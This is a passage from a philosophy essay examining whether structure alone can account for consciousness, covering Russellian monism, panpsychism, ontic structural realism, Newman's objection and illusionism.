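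Pereboom has given two arguments for closing it. The first was that introspection reveals the whole nature of an experience, and that this nature is simple, with no parts whose relations could make it up. Stoljar doubts that anyone can discover so much metaphysics just by feeling velvet, and he is surely right that seeming simple is different from being simple. Pereboom has since told him that the argument is not his considered view. In the second, we take any list of truths about relations, and about properties that rest on relations, and imagine them all holding while nobody feels velvet. If that is coherent, the feeling is something more than those relations and properties. Stoljar replies that whether it is coherent depends on whether the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, so the argument assumes its conclusion. This leaves a stalemate, because people who find the scenario plainly coherent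 take it as evidence about the feeling, and Stoljar thinks they have no right to be so sure.

Experience has structure too. A scale that we hear has an order of notes, and a headache can slowly get worse. Chalmers argues that this does not close the gap, because the structure is distinctively experiential. Orange resembles red more than it resembles green because of what the three colours are like, and one could know any amount about spatial and mathematical structure without knowing that. Alter and Nagasawa claim more modestly that experiences are not *merely* structural. Some physicalists reject even this, because they hold that an experience is wholly a matter of what it does. They therefore deny the third premise, and the argument contains no independent reason for them to accept it.

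### Whether talk of space is already talk of experience

The remaining version of the argument uses Chalmers's own definition, which identifies structural truths by their vocabulary. This avoids the problem with relations, but Stoljar found a problem with the word "space". In *Constructing the World* (2012), Chalmers proposed, as a first approximation, that spatial words refer to whatever properties normally cause our spatial experiences, much as "red" might refer to whatever normally makes things look red to us. On that proposal, a truth about squares is partly a truth about experiences. But the definition counts spatial words as structural vocabulary, so some structural truths imply truths about consciousness, which contradicts the argument's conclusion.

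Stoljar thinks that if spatial words are defined by laws and mathematics alone, without reference to experience, structural truths contain too little information to be the physical truths. He imagines knowing every truth about the Earth before life of the form "some object has one property, another object has another property, and a law connects the two properties." However many such truths he knew, he says, he could never learn from them that a volcano had erupted.

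Luke Roelofs (2017) reconciles Chalmers's two claims in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Roelofs supposes that certain mushrooms are the normal cause of a distinctive human experience. The same mushrooms could grow in a world where humans never evolved, so their growing in some possible world does not imply that anyone there has the experience. We would have to add that they have the same effects there as here, which compares two worlds. Roelofs therefore restricts the principle to say that structural truths about a world, taken alone, never imply that there is experience in that world.

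He also shows that every claim that one kind of truth doesn't follow from another needs this restriction, not just Chalmers's. For example, facts about ethics surely don't follow from facts about shapes. But suppose that a certain shape belongs, in the actual world, mostly to happy tortoises with a right not to be harmed, and that we name it the T-shape for that reason. If we then learn that the T-shape belongs, in some other world, to whatever mostly has it here, we can deduce that the other world contains creatures with rights.

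In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers answers a later paper in which Stoljar pressed the same objection. He points out that to refute physicalism he needs only one truth about consciousness that does not follow from the physical truths. That truth could be that a certain dog is conscious, and a definition of "square" that refers to human experience has no bearing on dogs. He also never thought that spatial words refer to space only through the experiences it causes, since its role in motion matters too. Something would still play that role in a zombie world, and he thinks it would deserve to be called space.

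Chalmers's main reply distinguishes two concepts of quantities like mass. We had ideas of distance and weight long before there was a science of them, and those ideas may well refer to how things feel. Physicists define mass by its place in their laws. Chalmers writes mass\* for a quantity defined only in this way, as *X* was in the Ramsey sentence above, and he does the same for space and time. Mass and mass\* are the same property under two concepts, and he can make the whole argument using the starred concepts. He thinks the gap that matters is between experience and structure, whichever of the two concepts we call physical. He also notes that many structuralists accept thin descriptions like Stoljar's as the whole physical truth, so the volcano example is unlikely to persuade them.

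These replies show that Chalmers is not being inconsistent, but they don't support the third premise. The starred version also suits a question about abstract minds better, because a mathematical structure has no everyday notion of space built in. But if bare structure then leaves out volcanoes as well as headaches, Tegmark could say that both omissions are illusions of the same kind. Chalmers separates the cases by saying that once we have explained how a volcano is built and what it does, nothing about it is left to explain, except perhaps how it looks and feels to us. The same kind of explanation of a headache would still leave the pain unexplained.

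### Dropping the premise about physics

Mărăşoiu disputes the first premise with the example "A bowl of cherries is on the table". This is a truth about physical objects, but he doubts that anyone could translate it into the language of particles and fields without losing something. If he is right, not every physical truth is structural. He adds that if a failure of translation were enough to prove dualism, it would also prove what Alter has called "cherry-bowl dualism", a deep divide between bowls of cherries and their particles.

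The argument concerns what one could deduce in principle, so it does not matter that no one will ever write the translation. On Chalmers's view, someone who knew the complete microphysical truth could work out where the water is by finding the stuff with the right structure and behaviour. Presumably she could find the cherries too. She might fail to deduce how they taste, but the missing truth would again be about experience. Mărăşoiu's objection would be stronger if, as some philosophers believe, even the truths about water do not follow from the truths about particles, because there would then be gaps everywhere, and the gap between physical truths and truths about consciousness would prove little.

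The argument can also be made without its first premise. Alter and Pereboom (2021), in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, suggest starting only from those physical truths that are purely structural and leaving open whether there are others. They also give a version that hardly mentions physics: some truths about experience do not follow from structural truths, so there is more to experience than structure, and most physicalist theories are false because they imply that there is not. They do not try to settle whether the argument succeeds.

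Their version also avoids some disputes about what physicists describe. The philosopher Alyssa Ney argues that physicists do characterise things as they are in themselves. They represent mass by a positive number, and they might represent another property, such as charge, by a different sort of mathematical object. Alter and Pereboom answer that such properties can still count as structural in Chalmers's sense, but the revised argument would survive even if Ney were right. It also suits the present question better, because an abstract person with a headache has, by hypothesis, a structure and nothing else. We don't need to settle what physics describes to ask whether her structure implies that she is in pain.

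Even if experience does not follow from structure, one could still deny that it is more than structure. Water is H₂O, although nobody could have learned this by analysing the word "water". Many physicalists believe that an experience is a physical state in the same way, and that we have two concepts of one thing. Chalmers objects that someone who knew the whole microphysical truth could deduce that water is H₂O, whereas the identity of pain with a brain state would be a basic principle that could not be deduced from anything further. He says that the only other principles like that in science are fundamental laws, which connect distinct things. Tegmark could side with these physicalists and say that pain is a certain mathematical pattern, although no one can deduce it. He has already said that nobody could prove his link between processing and feeling. The argument would not then refute him,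 but the central claim of his theory would be an identity that he can't explain.

### Russellian monism

If the argument works, it shows that experience involves more than structure, but not where the extra ingredient belongs. Dualists put it outside the physical world. Chalmers remarks that stripping matter down to structure makes dualism more plausible, and that Galileo and Descartes stripped it down this way when they moved colour out of the physical world and into the mind. Russellian monists put the extra ingredient in the intrinsic natures of physical things, which underlie the structure and which philosophers call quiddities or inscrutables.

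This gives them an answer to Hawking's question, or to Rosenberg's version of it. The equations describe a pattern, and the quiddities are the things that have it. In the Ramsey sentence for gravity, a quiddity is whatever fills the place of *X*. On this view, even a complete mathematical description of a person with a headache contains no headache, because it contains the variables but nothing that fills them.

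The theory is attractive partly because it promises to solve two problems together, since structure seems to need something that has it and experience seems to need a place in the physical world. Dualists struggle with the second problem, because if every movement of my hand away from a flame has a complete physical cause, the pain has nothing left to cause. Russellian monists hold that the pain, or its ingredients, is part of what the physical cause is. They reply to the zombie argument that we can coherently imagine only a creature that matches a person in structure but lacks the person's quiddities. They say a creature that matched in both would be conscious, and that it seems otherwise only because we know so little about quiddities.

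Philosophers dispute how much a quiddity contributes causally. Suppose that one quiddity underlies negative charge, but that a different one could have done so without changing how anything moves. Robert Howell concludes that quiddities are "just along for the causal ride". Some defenders reply that something can be a cause even if something else could have produced the same effect, and others deny that a different quiddity could have underlain the same behaviour. Either way, no measurement could tell the two cases apart. Tegmark made this complaint about properties beyond structure, and Russellian monists can answer it only by appealing to the experiences that each of us has, not to laboratory evidence.

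Russellian monists disagree about what the quiddities are. The panpsychists among them say that quiddities are experiences. The intrinsic nature of an electron's mass or charge would then be some very simple feeling, probably quite unlike pain or the sight of red. Amy Kind has asked whether anything so remote from our own experiences counts as experience. Philip Goff has defended a version in which the basic experience belongs to the cosmos as a whole rather than to its particles.

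Panprotopsychists suppose that there is nothing it is like to have a single basic quiddity, but that many of them in the right arrangement make up an experience. Consciousness could then be confined to some states of some animals. But the argument that led to this view may also count against it. If Mary could not deduce what red is like from structural truths, perhaps she couldn't deduce it from truths about non-conscious quiddities either. Alter replies that black-and-white textbooks can contain all the structural truths but perhaps not all the truths about quiddities, so Mary might never have had the relevant ones.

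On the physicalist version, the quiddities are physical properties that today's physics may not capture. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, attribute part of the recent interest in the theory to this version. There is no agreed account of what a physical quiddity would be. Pereboom has looked for candidates in the history of philosophy. One is prime matter, which Aristotelians thought must underlie all form. Another is solidity, which John Locke conceived as the ground of a body's power to keep other bodies out. But Mary could apparently learn about solidity in her room, and if so, it cannot be what her books left out. Kevin Morris doubts that the view is physicalist. His *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* (2016) argues that even if quiddities have roles beyond accounting for experience, they may still be tied to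 experience in a way that physicalists should find objectionable.

### Whether the filling has to be experience

In *Is Matter Conscious?* (Nautilus, 2017), the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch makes the panpsychist case for general readers. She argues that physicists have worked out the universe's software but not the hardware that runs it, and she proposes that the hardware is experience. On this view, an electron is a stream of tiny experiences that attracts and repels as the equations of physics require.

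Her case combines two claims, and one can accept the first without the second:

- Physical structure needs some concrete filling that is not itself purely structural.
- The filling is experience.

For the first, Mørch argues that a relation needs things to relate, and that without them we would have "a castle constructed out of thin air". Calling these things solid particles doesn't help, because solidity is only the tendency to keep other particles out, which is another relation. She adds that without something to fill the structure, nothing clearly separates the concrete universe from an abstraction, which amounts to the collapse problem.

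The fact that relations need things to relate does not show that physical things have a nature beyond their places in a structure. The two elements of the group described earlier are related to each other, yet they have no such nature. Ontic structural realists deny that physical things are any different. Rosenberg, who agrees with Mørch that structure needs carriers, had to take that claim as an axiom.

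Her other point bears directly on Hawking's question, which I think quiddities only partly answer. A universe that never existed could have had the same kinds of stuff as ours in a different arrangement. A full description of it would have to mention its quiddities as well as its structure, and it would still be merely possible. So quiddities can explain what a universe has that a bare structure lacks, but not why there is a universe. Alter and Pereboom discuss a similar gap in physics, which doesn't explain why the structure is as it is or why it exists at all. They grant that a critic might accept that the structure needs explaining but deny that the explanation requires anything like quiddities.

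To support her second claim, Mørch imagines someone who has never seen anything red or heard that the colour exists. One day this person hallucinates a red patch and learns what red is like, despite knowing nothing about tomatoes or wavelengths, or even that red is closer to orange than to green. Mørch concludes that we know at least one thing, experience, as it is in itself, and that it is the only candidate we know of for what physical structure needs. Our own brains show that some matter has an experiential side. When a critic calls it anthropomorphic to extend this to the rest of matter, she replies that making brains the sole exception would be a kind of human exceptionalism.

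This is only a reasonable guess. The person who sees red learns something without learning how red is related to other things, but it does not follow that redness consists in no relations, just as it does not follow for Stoljar's velvet. We know only one candidate for the filling, but there may be others. Mørch considers the panprotopsychist's alternative, in which the filling is neither conscious nor physical in the ordinary sense, and objects that it adds one mystery to another. The objection is fair, but a mysterious filling could still be the true one. She also says that the need for a filling has nothing to do with consciousness. That helps her against the charge of anthropomorphism, but it also means that the need for a filling is no evidence about what the filling is. A dualist can agree that structure needs a filling and still put consciousness somewhere else.

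### How small experiences could make one mind

Even if every particle in a brain has an experience, it isn't obvious why the brain, or the person, should have one too. William James raised this difficulty in 1890, and philosophers now call it the combination problem. One form of the problem concerns subjects. It seems possible for a hundred conscious beings to exist, however close together, without a hundred-and-first whose mind combines theirs. Another form concerns qualities. When I look at the sky, I experience a uniform blue. If countless tiny experiences of some other sort make up that experience, it is hard to see how they produce blue, or why they could not all occur in the same arrangement without any experience of blue.

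The second form threatens Russellian monists in particular, because it repeats their own argument against structure. They say that structure is not enough for experience, since we can conceive of structure without experience. Their critics say that micro-experiences are not enough for a human mind, since we can conceive of those micro-experiences without the mind.

Some of the versions described above avoid part of the problem. Panprotopsychists have no tiny subjects to add together, though they still have to explain how ingredients that are not experiences make up an experience of blue. If the basic subject is the cosmos, there is again nothing to add, but we need to explain how one vast experience gives rise to many separate human ones, which the Stanford entry treats as essentially the same problem. Others say that small experiences cause large ones, according to special laws, instead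 of being parts of them. This weakens their position considerably, because dualists also rely on special laws connecting matter with mind, and Russellian monists had claimed to do better.

Mørch believes that the combination problem is easier than the original one, because it is easier to see how conscious particles could form a conscious brain than how particles without consciousness could. She also notes that philosophers have worked on the new problem for much less time, so they may yet find a solution. She admits that many are unconvinced. Starting with conscious particles removes the puzzle of how experience arises at all, but nobody has shown how the experiences of electrons could produce the human experiences we wanted to explain, such as a headache.

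Another reply, which Pereboom takes from Leibniz, is that introspection does not show us everything about an experience. A taste can seem simple when it is a blend of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. Blueness may likewise seem simple but have countless parts that we fail to notice. This reply removes one reason for thinking that combination is impossible, but it does not explain how combination happens. It also weakens the case for the theory, because if an experience can have parts that we never notice when we attend to it, it might also consist in relations that we never notice. Our acquaintance with red or velvet would then be poor evidence that experience is more than structure.

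## The view that physical structure is all there is, experience included

If an experience can consist in relations that we never notice, it may need no hidden nature, and perhaps nothing else does either. Ontic structural realists hold that the whole physical world consists in relations, with no hidden nature behind them. Some philosophers and scientists think the same of the mind, and for them an experience of red is only a place in a pattern of similarities and differences. Someone who accepts both claims can begin to reply to Russellian monism.

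The best-known defence of the view about physics is *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. Konstantinou's seminar handout on the book, *"The Metaphysics of Relations" & "Objections to Ontic Structural Realism"* (2022), quotes its slogan, "There are no things. Structure is all there is." More precisely, Ladyman and Ross hold that the world has an objective modal structure that does not depend on the intrinsic properties of any individuals. "Modal" covers what must or could happen as well as what does. They still believe in tables and waves, but count them as real patterns, Daniel Dennett's term for regularities that simplify prediction. For example, a surfer can predict her ride from the wave without tracking every drop of water.

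### What physics counts against

The view grew out of a problem about scientific change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces the modern debate to the philosopher John Worrall, who asked in 1989 what a successful theory gets right if scientists later abandon it. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's equations for reflection and refraction. Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been right about the structure of light and wrong about its nature. Chemistry offers a similar case without equations. Chemists who thought burning released a substance called phlogiston already classed burning and breathing as the same kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier kept this classification when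 he replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

Worrall's conclusion allows for hidden natures that scientists keep getting wrong. In 1998 Ladyman argued for dropping these natures, partly because of what physicists had learned about particles and space. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom have the same mass and charge, and the same spread of possible positions. Measurements of their spins along any one direction give opposite results, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own beforehand. Whatever is true of one seems to be true of the other. Steven French and Michael Redhead argued that either the electrons are not individuals, or some further fact that no experiment could reveal settles which is which.

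Simon Saunders points out that we can still tell there are two electrons from the relation between them, because each has a spin opposite to the other's and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own. Critics object that a relation cannot make things distinct, since two things must already exist for it to hold between them. Structuralists answer that neither the things nor the relation need come first. They also note that the electrons' opposite spins do not follow from anything each electron has separately, whereas one person being taller than another follows from their individual heights.

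General relativity raises a similar problem about points of space and time. If we smoothly moved all the matter and geometry in a model of the universe to different points, keeping every relation among them, nothing observable would change. But if each point had its own identity, the result would be a different universe, and Einstein's equations would not determine which of the two we get. Many philosophers of physics conclude that a point has no identity apart from its place in the network of relations.

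These arguments don't force anyone to give up individual objects. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, for example, particles always have positions, which can distinguish them. The arguments also count only against facts about *which* electron is which, and a Russellian monist's quiddities concern *what* charge is in every electron. Two electrons could be fully interchangeable and still share a hidden nature. To reject quiddities, a structuralist therefore has to add Tegmark's objection that they explain nothing, which doesn't come from quantum physics.

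Philipp Berghofer argues that our best physics contains intrinsic properties, because a quantum field has its spin whether or not other fields exist. Hamlin replies that spin is structural because it takes mathematically defined values, such as 0, ½ and 1. But a number can label a property without showing that the property consists in relations, and Alyssa Ney took the use of numbers for mass as evidence that mass is not structural.

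### Relations and the things they relate

The most common objection to the slogan is that relations cannot exist without things to relate. Mørch had this in mind when she spoke of a castle built out of thin air, and several philosophers who otherwise sympathise with structuralism agree with her.

One reply is that we can study a relation such as "larger than" without caring what is larger than what. That is true of relations in the abstract, but the world is supposed to be concrete. Another reply is that the things in any relation are themselves structures, and that this continues without end. A molecule is a structure of atoms, and an atom is a structure of smaller things. Nobody knows whether the series ends, so this reply depends on what physics eventually finds.

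A third reply gives up the slogan but keeps most of the view. In *Ontic structural realism as a metaphysics of objects*, Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam accept that relations need objects, but hold that the objects have no existence or identity apart from the structure they belong to. Bertrand Russell rejected this idea for numbers in 1903 because he thought that whatever stands in an order must also be something in itself, and differ from other things as colours differ from sounds. But the elements of the two-element group seem to be a counterexample to his claim. Esfeld and Lam's reply seems to me to show that the view is coherent, though it does not show that the physical world resembles the group.

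*Panpsychism and Structural Realism* (Brüntrup, 2011) describes two worlds that the philosopher Peter Unger devised to test this view. In one, particles move through empty space. In the other, matter fills all of space except for tiny empty bubbles, each of which matches a particle in the first world, moving through the same places and obeying the same laws. A purely structural description fits both worlds, but they seem as different as a raisin and a hole in a cheese. A structuralist has to say that Unger has described one world twice. That is easier to accept once we ask what makes the matter in the second world "full", since the obvious answers, such as keeping other things out, describe behaviour that the bubbles share.

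### Keeping physics apart from mathematics

Tegmark accepts that the world is purely mathematical structure, but most ontic structural realists resist this view. They began as realists about science, and they want physicists to be describing something other than what mathematicians describe. Ladyman and French observe that "there is more mathematics than we know what to (physically) do with", so being mathematical cannot be enough for being physical.

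Bas van Fraassen objects that people who hold this view can no longer say what *is* enough. We ordinarily contrast a structure with whatever has it. If structure is all there is, that contrast disappears. The collapse problem then returns, because there is no longer a difference between a structure that something concrete has and one that exists only as mathematics.

Saunders replies that mathematics describes the structure of the world, and that we need not add that the structure is itself mathematical. This fairly states what structuralists believe, but van Fraassen asked what justifies the belief. French considers several ways of distinguishing physical from mathematical structure and finds causation the most promising, though not compelling. Ladyman and Ross can make little use of causation, because they think it matters less in more fundamental physics. They treat talk of causes as a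 practical substitute for talk of modal structure.

Modal structure is therefore the more natural answer. Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth also covers what would have happened had the Moon been spinning faster. Structuralists say that equations represent such facts about what would and must happen, and that the facts belong to the physical world. But a mathematical structure can include every possible history of the Moon, together with a relation that picks out the lawful ones. If that relation is only a label, like Chen's label for the actual arrangement of a field, real necessity must be something more than the structure. If it is more than a label, the mathematics has necessity too, and necessity no longer distinguishes physical structure from mathematical structure.

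I think structuralists should accept that real necessity is something more than elements and relations. They could still use the word "structure" for law-governed patterns, since Chalmers's definition of a structural truth already allows the vocabulary of laws as well as mathematics. They could then answer Hawking that what breathes fire into the equations is the fact that one state of the world really does bring about or constrain the next. This would be a modest addition, involving no hidden natures and no experience, but it would not be mathematics.

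Ladyman and Ross decline to say what makes the structure physical, writing, "That is a question we refuse to answer." They allow a metaphysical claim only if it helps to unify scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, and they think no answer to this question would do that. Hamlin objects that their rule leaves out mathematics, although every science depends on it, and that a fairer rule would count unifying physics with mathematics as an achievement. Even if their rule is sound, their refusal leaves open whether an abstract person can have a headache, because that depends on what difference physical existence makes.

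### Any three objects

An older objection also suggests that structure alone is not enough. In 1927 Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that, if so, we know almost nothing about that world.

Suppose a physicist says that the unperceived world contains three things, and that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but nowhere else. She has described a chain. Logicians often treat a relation as the list of ordered pairs it holds between, so "taller than" becomes a list of pairs with the taller thing first. If a relation is only a list, any three objects can form this chain, because we can list whatever pairs we like. For a spoon, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, we can pair the spoon with the Moon and the Moon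 with the Eiffel Tower.

| Structure | A relation that gives it to the three objects |
|---|---|
| Chain | (spoon, Moon), (Moon, Tower) |
| Ring | (spoon, Moon), (Moon, Tower), (Tower, spoon) |
| Hub | (spoon, Moon), (spoon, Tower) |

Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs like (spoon, spoon). A list can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible lists. Many of these have the same structure because they differ only in which object is in which position. Grouping those together leaves 104 different structures. Any three objects, including the spoon, the Moon and the Tower, have all 104, so the physicist has told us only that there are three things.

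The trick works for collections of any size. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a general proof, which amounts to copying the relation across. Suppose that *R* relates the members of one collection, and that *r* pairs each of them with a different member of another collection of the same size. We then define

*R*′ = the list of all pairs (*r*(x), *r*(y)) such that (x, y) is on the list for *R*.

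*R*′ is defined to connect the members of the second collection exactly as *R* connects those of the first. Newman wrote that "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure".

This matters for minds as well as physics. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, any sufficiently large heap of sand has the structure of a person with a headache. Someone who thinks the right structure is enough for pain must then either accept that the heap is in pain or say which relations count. Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about computation.

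Tegmark can avoid the objection as it stands because he begins with a definite structure, whose elements have no relations except those that define it, rather than with an unorganised collection that some relation is then claimed to organise. He faces a different difficulty, because he holds that every structure exists. The claim that a structure like this exists is therefore again uninformative, and only the claim that we are inside this one adds information.

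### What to add to bare form

Ladyman and Ross say that the problem does not arise for them because they do not treat relations as lists. The spoon and the Moon are on a list together, but nothing that happens to the spoon constrains the Moon the way one electron's spin constrains the other's. This is a good answer, but it relies on the same modal ingredient they needed to distinguish physics from mathematics. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi similarly proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the structural description. In *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (2010), Yudell argues that their proposal works only if one also restricts which relations count, which Melia and Saatsi had hoped to avoid.

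Newman had anticipated such a restriction. He called a relation fictitious if it consists only in which things it holds between, as with our lists, and he asked whether it would help to allow only real relations. He imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that connects *a* with each of the others but does not connect the others with one another. A bare list of the connected pairs would be fictitious. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. We would therefore have to exclude trivial relations too, and Newman saw no way to do so when all we know about the relations is which things they connect.

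The philosopher David Lewis later suggested that some relations are more natural than others, whatever we know about them. Chalmers favours a version of this idea that he takes from Rudolf Carnap, and he concludes that any structural description of the world needs something beyond logic at its base. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, reports two worries about appealing to natural relations. The first is that scientists' view of which relations are natural may change. This worry is weak, because a change in their view would not change which relations are natural. The second is that one may need non-structural language to pick these relations out, which is a more serious problem for anyone who claims that structure is everything.

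Another option is to say that we perceive some of the relations. Newman thought that Russell could save his theory by admitting direct knowledge of one relation between events, their closeness in time and space. He warned that idealists would then ask why we should not also know other non-structural properties directly. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong to say that we know only structure. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, thinks that this conceded less than most readers suppose, because Russell already believed that we perceive some relations and could use these to give his claim content. Holger Lyre has revived the idea for neuroscience, arguing that our sense organs carry spatial and temporal relations over from the world into the brain, so that we are acquainted with those very relations.

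Others deny that the claim was ever trivial. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two things Russell could have meant. One is that *some* relations or other fit the description, which tells us only how many things there are. The other is that the world's own relations form a definite structure, which tells us a great deal and leaves out only which objects occupy the places. For example, the spoon, the Moon and the Tower have all 104 structures, but only one of these is their order by weight.

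Votsis makes a related point with arithmetic. We can work out on paper that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two piles of objects and reach 256, we have learned something about the piles. Likewise, set theory supplies every possible structure, and we learn by experiment which one our observations fit. His example helps only because we are counting particular piles. Similarly, the structure an experimenter finds is informative because it belongs to a relation she has picked out by observation, not merely to some relation or other.

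Siddharth (2020) argues that consciousness supplies what is missing, because we know the intrinsic nature of our own experiences and thereby know what it is for something to exist concretely. If we assume that relations in the unperceived world are concrete in the same way, a mere list of pairs no longer counts as one. Russell could have accepted this, since he thought we were ignorant only of what lies outside experience. But it does not help anyone who thinks that experience is also just structure, because it relies on our knowing that experience is more than structure.

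Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. He proposes returning to one of its original motivations, the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. The complaint seems right about most of the replies, which rely on necessity, naturalness, perception or concreteness as well as form. Brüntrup goes further, arguing that only the intrinsic natures of things can settle which relations hold between them. That does not follow, because a law could connect two events without either having a hidden nature. Newman's argument is therefore better evidence against pure form than for Russellian monism.

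### Experience as a place in a pattern

Someone asked what orange is like will probably say that it is between red and yellow. Structuralists about experience think that this kind of answer can, in principle, be complete. They picture colours as points in a space, where the distance between two points represents how different the colours look, so orange is closer to red than to green. On their view, to be an experience of orange is to occupy orange's place in the whole pattern, and there is no further orange quality that occupies it.

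Kleiner distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that structure is all we can *know* about experience. The weaker claim allows for private qualities that no one can describe. The stronger view denies that such qualities exist, and only this denial would remove the need for something beneath structure.

Even the bolder claim does not make experience part of physics. Distances in colour space measure how alike colours *look*, and Chalmers replies that experiential structure of this kind is not what physicists describe. A structuralist who wants to include experience in the physical world must also identify the likeness between two colours with a physical relation, such as a likeness between patterns of brain activity. Lyre's neurophenomenal structuralism connects the structure of experience to the structure of brain activity. This is easier than showing that the two are the same, and a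 dualist would also expect them to match.

### Swapping the colours

John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both would have learned to call the violet "violet", so neither would ever notice. If such an inversion is possible, two people can have the same structure but different experiences.

Suppose that hues lay evenly around a clock face, with red at twelve, yellow at three, green at six and blue at nine. A half turn would swap red with green and yellow with blue but keep the distance between any two hues the same, so it would be a symmetry of the colour space. If two people's colour experiences were related by this half turn, a structuralist would have to say that their experiences do not differ at all.

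Human colour experience is less regular than a clock face. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw each in place of the other would disagree with the rest of us about which was lighter. In *Is my red your red?* (2023), Genji Kawakita and colleagues tested how much of this pattern people share. They collected judgements of similarity among 93 colours, then had a program match one group's colours with another's using only those judgements. For groups with typical colour vision, it matched red with red and blue with blue, but it could not match the colours of a typical group with those of a colour-blind group. The judgements are evidently irregular enough to identify each colour by its similarities to the others.

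This makes a hidden swap of our own colours unlikely, but it does not rule out replacing them all. We can imagine someone who has, in place of our colours, qualities that no human has ever experienced, arranged in exactly the same irregular pattern. Similarity judgements would not reveal the difference, and a structuralist must deny that there is one. I find this case easier to conceive than Locke's, because it requires no symmetry. A structuralist can fairly answer that it begs the question, since it assumes that qualities are distinct from their arrangement.

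A creature with only one experience is a harder case. Suppose one creature feels only a constant ache all its life, and another sees only an unchanging blue. Each has a structure with one element and no contrasts, so a simple version of structuralism implies that the two experiences feel the same. A structuralist might appeal to experiences the creatures *could* have had, which would place the ache and the blue in different patterns, but then what each creature feels would depend on experiences that never occur. Or she might say that there is no experience without contrast, which is possible but which no one has established.

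### Newman's problem in the study of consciousness

Scientists who describe experience by its structure face Newman's objection. Suppose the claim that a creature's experience has a certain structure means only that some relation of the right form exists among the qualities of that experience. Then an itch, a smell of coffee and a patch of red have the structure of a chain and also of a ring, so the claim tells us only how many qualities there are.

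With people, we can get around this by pointing, for example by showing someone two colour samples and explaining that we mean how alike they look. Kleiner notes that we cannot do this with systems that do not share our language. His main example is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Its supporters calculate an elaborate mathematical structure from a description of a physical system and hold that this structure captures what the system experiences, but they give no translation from the mathematics into feelings. Chalmers calls this the theory's Rosetta Stone problem. Kleiner thinks the problem is worse, because on the usual understanding of structural claims there is nothing definite to translate.

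Kleiner responds by requiring something *in the experience* to correspond to each relation. When we see red and orange together, we are aware of their similarity as well as the colours themselves. The mere existence of such an awareness would not connect it with any particular relation. Nor is it enough that the awareness and the relation involve the same number of qualities, because very different relations can hold between two things. He therefore compares how the awareness and the relation behave when the experience changes. If orange gives way to blue, the similarity with red disappears, and the mathematical relation should no longer hold. If a change leaves the relation in place, the awareness should remain. A structural claim is true only if the two always persist or disappear together.

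This is an improvement, because nobody can satisfy the condition by writing out a list. However, Kleiner acknowledges a limit. His test depends on changes that preserve a relation, and some relations are so irregular that no change preserves them except the one that leaves everything as it was. He proves that no awareness can correspond to such a relation. He treats this either as a reason to refine the test or as a sign that these relations are not legitimate parts of the structure of experience.

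The limit is awkward for structuralists, because they relied on irregularity to answer the swapped-colours objection. The irregularity can still come from several relations together, such as similarity and lightness, if each is regular enough to pass the test, but it cannot come from a single irregular measure of distance.

Kleiner also assumes that there are experiences for the mathematics to describe. He points out that nobody experiences colours *as* a metric space, and says that giving experience a mathematical structure is a way of describing it. We can therefore use his test to check whether a description fits someone's experience, but not whether an abstract structure has any experience.

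### The residue as a mistake

Structuralists can also give the illusionist reply to people who are sure that red has a quality beyond its place in the pattern, which is that those people are wrong. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who popularised the name "illusionism" in 2016, holds that our brains represent our experiences as having private, indescribable qualities, but that nothing has them. Dennett defended a similar view for decades. On this account, we need to explain why people judge that experience has a non-structural residue, but not the residue itself.

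When someone says that no list of relations could capture the feel of velvet, defenders of this view argue, her words have causes in her brain. If those causes are physical, as most neuroscientists suppose, then a complete physical explanation of her words will not include something beyond structure, and she would have said the same thing without it. Her conviction is therefore poor evidence that it exists. A Russellian monist can reply that this further thing is the inner nature of those very causes. But the physical account explains her words only by how those causes behave, and it remains unclear why their inner nature should make her judgement about it accurate.

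The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but a pain that merely seems to hurt does hurt. As Brüntrup puts it, "If something feels like pain, it is pain." Illusionists reply that "seems" is ambiguous. It can mean that there is a painful feeling, which they deny if the feeling is supposed to be private and indescribable. It can also mean that the brain represents a pain and the person judges that she has one, which they accept and think is all that ever happens. They agree that people are in pain and that it matters, but reject the theory that pain is a private, indescribable feeling.

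Each side is likely to think the other has missed the point. Someone with a headache will find it hard to believe that she is merely making a judgement, and an illusionist will expect her disbelief and attribute it to the illusion. Illusionism would be more persuasive if psychologists could explain in detail why brains form this judgement and why it is so hard to give up. The premise that some truths about consciousness are not purely structural would then lose most of its support.

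Even if experience is nothing more than physical structure, it does not follow that mathematics alone is enough for consciousness. The complete description of a person with a headache includes the brain states that lead her to judge that she is in pain. But if judging has to happen in a head or a machine, a person who exists only as mathematics makes no judgements, so she would be neither in pain nor under the illusion of being in pain.

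## The view that the right causal organisation must be physically realised

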